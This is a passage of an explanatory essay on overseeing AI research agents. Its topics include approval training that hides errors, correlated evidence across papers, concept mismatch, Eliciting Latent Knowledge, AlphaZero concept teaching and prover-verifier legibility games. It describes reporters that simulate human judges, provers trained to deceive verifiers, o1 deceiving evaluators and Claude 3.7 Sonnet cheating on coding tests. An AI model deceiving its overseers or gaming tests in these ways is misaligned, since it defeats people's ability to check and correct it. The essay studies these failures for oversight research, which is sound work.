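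Human alignment researchers face the same difficulty, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to expect worse from agents. One is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a set of reports and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' complaints might eliminate 85 of those 90, but it leaves the ten they missed. The agent now makes 15 errors, of which reviewers miss two-thirds. Its work has improved a great deal, but a clean review is now much weaker evidence that no errors remain, and anyone who still expects reviewers to catch 90% of errors will be far too confident.

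Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In one example from the paper, an agent gives the name "scheming_test.py" to a file that the model under test can read, which reveals the purpose of the test. A reviewer might not look for this, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. Abouzaid noticed similarly inhuman mistakes in the First Proof answers. The file name would be easy to fix once someone noticed it, but models can pick up much subtler clues, including who or what wrote a piece of text.

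Reviewers may also have to hurry. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that this work depends on building institutional capacity, which more intelligent agents would not provide on their own.

### Ten papers that agree

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right about its own evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the new agent is not scheming as if it is. After the first paper, a reader who started with even odds should put the odds at 3 to 1 that the agent is not scheming.

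How much the other nine papers add depends on how the ten are related. If all ten are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three, and together they give 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If they are completely dependent, the other nine add nothing and the odds stay at 3 to 1. The chance of scheming could therefore be about 1 in 59,000 or 1 in 4, given the same ten papers.

Real research will usually fall somewhere in between, but even slight dependence makes an enormous difference. Suppose the papers are independent except that all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI models work, and there is a probability *p* that this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent would pass the tests as easily as an honest one. The combined odds are then

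1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/3¹⁰) to 1.

If *p* is 1%, this comes to about 100 to 1. A thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption could not raise the odds above that. To raise them further, researchers would have to test the assumption or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of papers that all assume the "persona selection model", the theory that an AI model behaves as a character it learned in training. Papers can also be related because the agents that wrote them share weights and training data, or because the reviewers share a bias. Some links, such as a shared technique, are easy to spot, but others are harder to see, and a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

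Relying on fewer papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent picks the ten most important out of ten thousand, the reader has to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a body of research into a few new studies for people to check.

### How strong is the argument?

Readers who know that some AI-generated research is bad, but not which parts, can discount all of it, perhaps giving a million AI-generated papers the weight of a few thousand human ones. Bad research would then mostly waste effort, and decision-makers would stay close to what they believed before. This seems right for the kinds of error that people already know about, but it is less reassuring about shared assumptions. The discount should depend on *p*, the chance that an assumption is wrong, and readers have no good way to estimate that chance if nobody has thought to question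 the assumption.

Shared errors also have the advantage that people can fix them in every agent at once. If someone discovers that every agent misreads a certain kind of experiment, a new instruction may correct them all by the next day, whereas persuading a field of human scientists could take years. But someone has to discover the error first, and using agents from several developers would help because their mistakes should overlap less, although agents that learned from the same published papers could still share the papers' assumptions.

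Carlsmith thinks developers can use large amounts of easily checked alignment research to improve how they evaluate the rest. Anthropic has a similar hope for the April study, since better ways of learning from a weak teacher might help train agents on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues propose practicing on questions that an expert can answer reliably but a non-expert can't. Researchers could then measure how much an oversight method helps the non-expert. This is probably the best available plan, but developers would eventually have to apply the method to questions that no expert can answer. In the April study, a method that scored 0.97 on chat scored 0.47 on code, and both tasks had known answers.

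Researchers also get more feedback about alignment than the argument might suggest. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had thought that heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might make models deceptive, and some early models trained this way did show worrying signs. For example, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests. Researchers could see these problems and work on them while the stakes were fairly low. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that techniques tested on these models will keep working on models more capable than people.

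Much therefore depends on whether successive generations of models are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest studying this by training a system to predict a new generation's failures from what researchers knew about the previous one. Researchers could measure the system's accuracy by checking its predictions against the known failures of past generations. These checks would be least informative about rare and catastrophic failures, because the record would contain few or no examples of them.

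## When the system's concepts do not match human ones

Formal proofs and outcome tests both rely on people knowing what a result is about. Someone has to read the theorem's statement or decide whether a benchmark measures deception. This becomes harder when a research agent works with concepts that people don't have.

An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent a subject. An ontology mismatch occurs when a system's concepts have no ready counterpart among those of its overseers. Suppose the bird charity's agent gets its best results by calculating a certain number from the program's internals and skipping photographs for which that number is high. The number depends on the light, the angle of the wings and a dozen other things, and no word or short phrase describes what it measures. The charity can use the number without knowing what it means.

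People can fail to follow a result for reasons unrelated to its concepts. The result may be long. Alpöge's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines, but a proof of that length could consist entirely of steps that any student would recognize. The result may be technically difficult, in which case some specialist already has the concepts and the charity can hire one. Or the notation may be unfamiliar. Writing XLV as 45 changes only the notation, whereas someone who has never encountered zero has to learn a new concept.

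Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that a mismatch is also different from the opacity of a model's internals. Nobody fully understands the internals of a neural network that predicts protein shapes, but any biochemist can read its output, a list of atom positions. Conversely, researchers could trace every step of a network's calculation and still find a quantity they have no concept for. Carter worries about AI agents developing their own conventions, and mentions that some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, stopped using English. This change of notation doesn't show that the agents were expressing new ideas.

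### Three grades of mismatch

Mismatches differ in how much work it takes to overcome them.

A concept is translatable if someone can define it in terms that people already use. For example, the charity's number might turn out to be "the share of similar-looking photographs that have a different label". Nobody had a word for this, but a volunteer who hears the definition then has the same concept the system uses.

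A concept is learnable if no short definition is enough to convey it but people can acquire it through examples and practice. Zero was probably like this for people who had only counted objects. Much of what medical students learn about reading X-rays is also like this.

A concept is unlearnable if people could never acquire it, however good the teaching. A dog can't learn what a prime number is, and there may be concepts that people likewise can't learn.

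Whether people can learn a concept depends on who is learning it and how long they have. A concept that takes a specialist five years to master is learnable, but not in time for a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

A system could explain its concepts to people, but they would need some way to tell whether the explanation was faithful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is difficult. They imagine an AI system that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and choose the actions whose results look good.

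Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. One sequence might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and the footage would look perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that the camera would be showing a fake.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

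| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that fools everyone | No | Yes |

People can supply correct answers only for cases like the first two. The reporters disagree only about the convincing fake, which people would label incorrectly. If such a case got into the training data, the wrong label would favor the human simulator.

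*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems about highly capable systems. If the people who grade the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system ends up simulating the graders. If the graders are perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates them, provided the method doesn't favor any one of the systems that score equally well. The second theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system instead of grading its behavior.

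Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the people share the same concepts, so the problem of the two reporters does not depend on an ontology mismatch. A mismatch makes the problem worse by interfering with the obvious remedies.

### Why the obvious remedies fall short

One remedy is to train on harder cases, in which someone secretly operates the vault and tries to fool the other people watching. Suppose the cameras have a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would miss the attack, but the operator knows what happened and can provide the right label. This catches a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that simulates a person who checks all hundred flaws, which would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

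AI assistants could help people learn the physics. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that training a network can produce predictive knowledge with far fewer resources than doing science. For example, building a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than building one that only predicts its shape. People would then fall behind unless they put much more into explanation than into prediction.

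People might instead adopt the system's own model of the world, since it makes the best predictions. But that model may not include concepts such as "diamond" or "thief". This is manageable if the model records what is at each point in space, because a simple search through the points would find the diamond. However, the best model might describe the vault in terms that don't correspond to objects at all. People who adopted it could then predict the footage very well without knowing whether the diamond was gone.

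Developers could also try to favor the translator by preferring simple reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a translator needs only a mapping from the system's concepts to human ones. But the mapping gets longer as the system's concepts get further from human ones, and the model of human thinking stays the same size. A preference for simplicity could therefore select the human simulator in the cases where people most need a translation.

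Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing slow reporters was more promising, because the translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make this work. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a random number to choose between stories that fit the footage.

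These are all worst-case arguments, which show that a method could fail but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues doubted that AI systems would see the world as, say, vibrating strings. They were more worried about messy mismatches, where a system does part of its thinking in ways that have no short description. They were also very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty came from matching up concepts, and said it could be 50% or 5%.

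### The same problem in a research report

The charity's agent has to explain its method in its paper. Suppose its developer trained it on reviewers' ratings of its explanations. The agent could describe the strange number as well as words allow, or it could write whatever a reviewer would conclude from the graphs. Both policies would have produced the same explanation and earned the same rating for every earlier result that reviewers could check.

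Suppose the paper instead says that the method "skips mislabeled photographs". Reviewers look at 200 of the skipped photographs and find that 180 have the wrong label, so they accept the explanation. But the number may measure something else that tends to go with wrong labels in this collection. In photographs from a rainforest, it might pick out rare birds with correct labels. A charity that believed the explanation would use the method there without testing it. A clumsy but honest description of the number would have given the charity a reason to run a test first.

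Reviewers can test an explanation by asking what else would be true if it were right. If the method skips photographs because their labels are wrong, it should stop skipping them once someone corrects the labels. The reviewers could correct all 180 labels and run the method again. If it still skips most of the photographs, the explanation is wrong.

This helps wherever reviewers can observe what happens, but it helps less with claims about how a future model will behave when it has real power. For machine-checked mathematics, the main danger, which Bastounis and colleagues raised, is that readers learn a wrong method from the written explanation.

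### Does every concept have a translation?

Some philosophers think that untranslatable concepts are common in the history of science, and others think the idea makes no sense.

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a revolution changes what a field's words mean. Astronomers before Copernicus, for example, counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Kuhn called theories on either side of such a change "incommensurable". He explained in a 1983 paper that he meant no single language can express both theories without loss. Many critics had taken him to mean, more broadly, that nobody could compare them. Kuhn's examples are concepts that people can learn but not translate. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston, and no modern word or phrase can replace "phlogiston" everywhere they used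 it, but a historian can learn to use the word as they did.

Past revolutions took generations, but Carter worries that AI systems could compress such changes into years or months and that people would struggle to keep up. Even learnable concepts would be a problem if they arrived faster than anyone could learn them.

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea that a creature could have concepts we could never translate. Anyone who claims this must explain why the creature's noises count as a language, and the natural explanation is that it uses them to say true things about the world. But Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a sentence being true apart from translating it. For example, we know what would make the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true because we know it means that snow is white. If he is right, the idea of a sentence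 that is true but untranslatable makes no sense.

Davidson also doubted that anyone could show that a few concepts were untranslatable. To work out what strangers mean, an interpreter has to assume that most of their beliefs are true. If one of their sentences still sounds odd, they may have a different concept or just a different opinion, and Davidson thought nothing could force the interpreter to conclude that the concept was different.

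AI systems are a problem for Davidson's argument because they can succeed whether or not we can translate what they do. A program that correctly predicts thousands of protein shapes has captured something about proteins, even if no one can put it into words. Davidson's defenders could reply that people understand the predictions, and that the rest is machinery without concepts. This may be right, but it doesn't help a reviewer who can't follow the machinery.

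Thomas Nagel raises a stronger objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could talk and reason with each other but could never understand general relativity, and they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Adults may likewise be unable to understand things that some other kind of mind could.

Davidson's advice to look for agreement would also badly mislead someone interpreting a human simulator. They would find it the easiest speaker to understand, because it always reports what people would have concluded anyway.

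### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more optimistic. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary of one part of the world that keeps the information relevant to distant parts. For example, an oven's temperature is enough to predict how long a cake will take, even though nobody can track every molecule of air inside. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries like this, and that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones.

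Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two distant parts of a tank of gas, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may use different concepts, but each one's concepts must explain everything that connects the two parts. Alice's concept *C* is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

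1. P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *C*) = P(*X*₁ | *C*) × P(*X*₂ | *C*). Once Alice knows *C*, looking at one part tells her nothing more about the other.
2. *C* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). She can work out *C* from either part alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. By the theorem, Alice can be sure of calculating *C* from Bob's concepts, whatever they are, if and only if *C* is natural. If *C* is natural, the two parts share it, and Bob's concepts must capture everything they share, so those concepts determine *C*. For the other direction, Bob's only "concept" might be a complete record of *X*₁, or of *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases, so *C* must be calculable from either part alone. Approximate versions of the conditions give an approximate guarantee.

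If "diamond" is a natural concept in this sense, it can be calculated from any adequate model of the vault, however alien that model looks. But natural concepts don't exist for every pair of observations. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the calculation, so training could still produce the human simulator even though a translation exists.

The theorem's most important limit for automated research is that it requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. An agent that has discovered something new will usually predict better than its readers do. The theorem may then guarantee that the agent's model contains people's old concepts, but not that people can express the agent's new one.

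### Do different minds converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite several kinds of evidence that minds share concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down what a word could mean. Researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks. Different networks also seem to represent the world in similar ways.

Commenters on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) objected that even people, with nearly identical brains, develop different concepts. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this third island was a refuge for emergencies, but in some cases there was no island there.

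Wentworth replied that minds don't have to use all the same abstractions. For example, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. This fits the case of the anthropologists, who were missing a concept and eventually learned it. It also allows for AI systems to have natural concepts that people lack. One commenter suggested that people today might be living in a "pre-0 culture" without knowing it.

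The evidence from neural networks is weaker than it first looked. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks get higher scores by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, one from each network, so two networks with 50 layers each offer 2,500 chances of a lucky match.

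To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that one network's response to a picture was paired with the other's response to an unrelated item. They then counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The growing overall similarity largely disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items were close neighbors. For example, two networks might both place a robin near other small songbirds, but at different distances.

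*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond close neighbors but weakens as the measure gets stricter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models before and after they settle on an answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their similarity was 0.875 before and 0.274 after. The models seem to take in a problem in much the same way and then process it differently.

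Current models also learn from largely the same human text and photographs, which could produce shared concepts even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. All this is decent evidence that AI systems will have counterparts for everyday concepts such as "bird". It is much weaker evidence about concepts a research agent develops while working on an unsolved problem, because it cannot learn those from human text.

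### Sampling "The Alien Space of Science"

An idea can also be strange because nobody would have thought of it, even if everyone can understand it. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for such ideas. They started with 16,068 papers on language models. A language model broke each paper into short statements of its methods, and a clustering program grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". They defined a research direction as a set of three atoms.

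They then trained two models. The coherence model learned which atoms appear together in papers, so it can score how plausible a new combination is. The availability model learned from the past work of 39,791 authors, and it scores how close a combination is to what groups of them already do. It takes the median over the closest authors, because a single prolific generalist could otherwise make almost any idea look available. The final score for a combination is

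(1 − *β*) × coherence − *β* × availability,

with both quantities on a common scale. A higher *β* pushes the search further from what existing researchers are likely to propose. Artiles and colleagues set *β* to 0.7, scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations and kept the best 300. Claude turned each one into a short proposal.

The proposals were varied. A measure of how many distinct ideas a collection contains gave 225 for the 300 proposals. It gave only 57 for 300 combinations that Claude chose in separate conversations, but 198 when Claude chose them all at once and could see its earlier choices. Random combinations scored 250, so variety is easy to get if quality doesn't matter.

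The evidence on quality is weaker. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each read one proposal per method. The system's ideas and Claude's tied with an average score of 4.03, and random combinations scored 3.75, slightly above Gemini's 3.68. With ten ideas per method, these differences could easily be due to chance. Claude wrote up every proposal, including the random ones, and may have made poor combinations sound sensible. In a larger contest with an AI judge, the system's ideas won 55.6% of their matches and Gemini's won 54.4%. When only the better half of each method's ideas took part, the system's won 72.2% and Gemini's won 58.9%.

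Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict real research. They rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025 and listed the 10,000 highest-scoring combinations out of about 1.1 million. When they scored by coherence alone, the list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, against about 21 expected by chance. But only 29 of the 762 had never appeared in an earlier paper, against about 12 expected by chance. Setting *β* to 0.4 raised the number of these new combinations to 40. At 0.6 it fell to 16, little better than chance, and at 0.9 the list contained no combinations from 2025 papers.

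The test therefore gives little support to the 0.7 setting that produced the 300 proposals. But a one-year test isn't entirely fair to the system, because ideas that researchers are unlikely to think of should take longer than that to appear. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that only a study lasting many years could show whether such ideas become productive. Two of them co-founded the work's funder, a company that develops research-discovery tools.

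Whether or not the ideas are good, any ontology mismatch they involve is translatable. Every atom comes from a published paper, and Artiles and colleagues list the inability to create new atoms as a limitation. Researchers already know these three concepts, though they may never have combined them.

### Is there any "alien science" yet?

People use the phrase "alien science" both for results that are unlikely to occur to anyone and for results that nobody can understand. Artiles and colleagues mean the first. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), which reports on a review led by Hector Zenil, uses the phrase for discoveries that work but are difficult for people to understand. Zenil's review forecasts what future systems might do and provides no example of an unlearnable concept.

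Wen and colleagues described one of their agents' methods as alien, but it can be translated into human concepts. It mainly keeps the training examples whose labels fit the similarities the strong model detects among examples. Superhuman chess programs provide better evidence of concepts that humans can learn, since researchers have taught some of the programs' concepts to grandmasters.

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is harder to classify. Readers found and repaired errors in fourteen of OpenAI's proofs within days, so they could follow at least those arguments. Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof, but its length is enough to explain that, and Alpöge traced the argument to a method from a neighboring part of number theory. Every new concept in a formal proof is defined in terms of older ones, so in a strict sense it can always be translated. But a definition can run to thousands of lines,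 and a mathematician could check every line without seeing what the concept is for.

There seems to be no documented case in which capable people tried hard to learn the concepts in a current system's result and failed. Such a case would be hard to establish, since the failure might be due to bad teaching, the length of the material or too little time. It would also be easy to miss, because a system that behaves like the human simulator would describe its unlearnable concept in familiar words, and reviewers would think they had understood it.

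## Teaching and explaining unfamiliar results to people

AI systems can help teach people concepts they don't yet have but are able to learn, and researchers have tried this with some of the best chess players in the world. The teacher also needs a way to check whether the teaching worked, because a reader may enjoy an explanation without learning the idea.

### Testing whether someone has understood

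Suppose a volunteer at the bird charity has read an explanation of the strange number that determines which photographs the agent's method skips. To test whether the volunteer understood it, the charity could show them 100 new photographs and ask which ones the method will skip. It would have to compare the answers with those of people who never saw the explanation, because a high score doesn't always show understanding. If the method skips ten of the photographs, someone who says "keep" every time will get 90% right.

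The charity could also ask the volunteer to use the idea on a new problem, such as mislabeled recordings of birdsong. This tests whether the volunteer can adapt the technique, which is closer to what mathematicians want from a proof. But failure is hard to interpret, since the idea may not work for birdsong.

Another way to test whether a reader understands a result is to plant an error in one step of the argument and see whether they notice. This suits theorems, which often give the reader no new cases to predict. But a careful proofreader can catch a wrong sign without knowing why the proof works, so the error should be in the main idea.

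Asking readers whether they understood an explanation is easy, but people are bad at judging their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. They lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth".

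The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could give scientists the same illusion. A scientist whose AI model predicts accurately may feel that they understand the subject when they can only run the model. Messeri and Crockett also warn that scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test, and that they may mistake the tools for neutral observers. They base these warnings on earlier psychology research, not on an experiment with scientists. The warnings seem even more relevant to research agents, which can supply a fluent explanation with every result.

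### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. It never studied human games, so it may have found ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

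AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many ways the game could continue. For each position, its network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present. They then looked for weights that satisfy

*v* · *z*(chosen line, step *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line, step *t*) for every step *t*.

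The concept had to be at least as strong throughout the line AlphaZero chose as in a line it rejected. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights can meet these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This sets most of the weights to zero and keeps the concept simple.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught by training an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, on positions that strongly showed the concept. A concept passed only if the student disagreed with AlphaZero on most of the concept's positions before training and improved on ones it had not seen after training. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

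The researchers also tested for novelty. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the main patterns in how the network represented each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Passing this test is fairly weak evidence that no human had the idea, but the grandmasters described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

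Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then showed them the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, without naming or describing the concepts. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports percentages, from which the number of correct answers can be calculated.

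| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, planning to retreat it to the grandmaster's square afterward. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that, in one continuation, AlphaZero could give up its queen and still stand better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster explained why the provocation was clever. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

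Another grandmaster seems not to have learned a concept about gaining space while behind in material. This player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but not in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may take more examples to learn.

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. A difference this large would arise by chance roughly 4% of the time if the answers were independent, but they are not, since each player answered several puzzles on each concept. Almost half of the gain came from one player, and the fourth grandmaster got only one more puzzle right.

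The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they learned to guess the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play without learning any particular concept. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the AI student, which learned much less from random positions, but not for people. However, the scoring may have understated what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

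The AlphaZero study is still the best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts from examples, but chess is unusually easy to teach this way. AlphaZero can supply any number of positions that show the same concept, and it plays better than anyone, so its moves are good enough to use as the correct answers. A research agent that proves one theorem with a strange new idea may have no second example of that idea.

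Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for language models, in which the model would teach its concepts in conversation and adapt to what the person already knows. This would be hard to evaluate because the person's replies shape the lesson, so no two people would get the same one. Carter wants developers to build separate systems that explain findings rather than make them.

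### New words for a model's concepts

Chess grandmasters use words like "fork" and "pin" to avoid long descriptions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will also need new words for the concepts of AI systems. Existing words can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment, whereas a made-up word would remind people that it might not.

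Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful because people can't easily reuse or combine long descriptions, though they accept that a long enough description in ordinary language may convey the same idea. Someone without the word "house", for example, would struggle to talk about houseboats.

They also tried creating such words by adding an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. To find out what makes Gemma, a small Google model, grade an answer highly, they had it answer questions several times and grade its own answers, then trained a new word on the best and worst ones. Gemma's average grade was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense,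 Gemma refused, as if the request were dangerous. This suggests that Gemma gives refusals low grades, but the researchers could also have learned that by reading the grades.

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. To test a description, they put it into a request in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven concepts, such as flattery and brevity, the new words produced an average of 92% of the intended change in behavior, while descriptions that a second model compiled from Gemma's answers produced 83%.

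A description can pass this test and still mean nothing to a person. The researchers trained a new word to make Gemma answer in one sentence, and Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for it. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini, a larger model that had never seen the new word. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". The test shows only whether a model can use a description, so someone still has to test whether people can.

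People also already had all seven concepts. In a harder experiment, the researchers trained a word for answers that would be more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded in 67% of cases with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. But nobody tested whether the word could teach a person what those answers had in common.

New definitions can also make a proof shorter. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size once it can use a shared library of concepts. If the same pattern appears forty times, someone can define it once and refer to it by name. An AI system that never introduces such definitions will write proofs that are longer and harder to follow than necessary. Size does seem to affect how comprehensible a proof is, but it can't be the only factor, since the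 Riemann proof still had no human reader after a rewrite made it about 150 times shorter.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can also train a model to write more legibly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

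The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier estimates whether they are correct. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it gets a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it gets a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

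The sneaky prover's solutions are deliberately wrong, and their errors get harder to spot as the verifier learns from earlier ones. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions end up always correct and accepted, and no sneaky prover can fool the verifier, though in practice the models only approached this.

The training also helped people, although the prover was trained to convince only the small verifier. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They became worse at catching the sneaky ones, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a potentially flawed pilot study. If it is right, training a model to write clearly this way also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, and developers would have to keep the deceptive model away from readers.

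The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed this, but they suspect a verifier can be too weak to check anything. That would be a problem for people overseeing a system far more capable than they are.

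The method also reduces accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the model trained with this method and 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and then a translator learns to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier can check.

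The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original method got only 22.3%. But their models were small, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, so a translator could write a clear solution unrelated to how the solver found the answer. Such a solution would be enough for checking the answer but not for learning the solver's method.

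Models don't seem to become easier to follow just by becoming more capable. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 written chains of reasoning from 12 models. They gave the first part of each chain to weaker models and measured how often those models could reach the right answer. This is a version of the test in which a learner has to use what it was taught, with small AI models as the learners.

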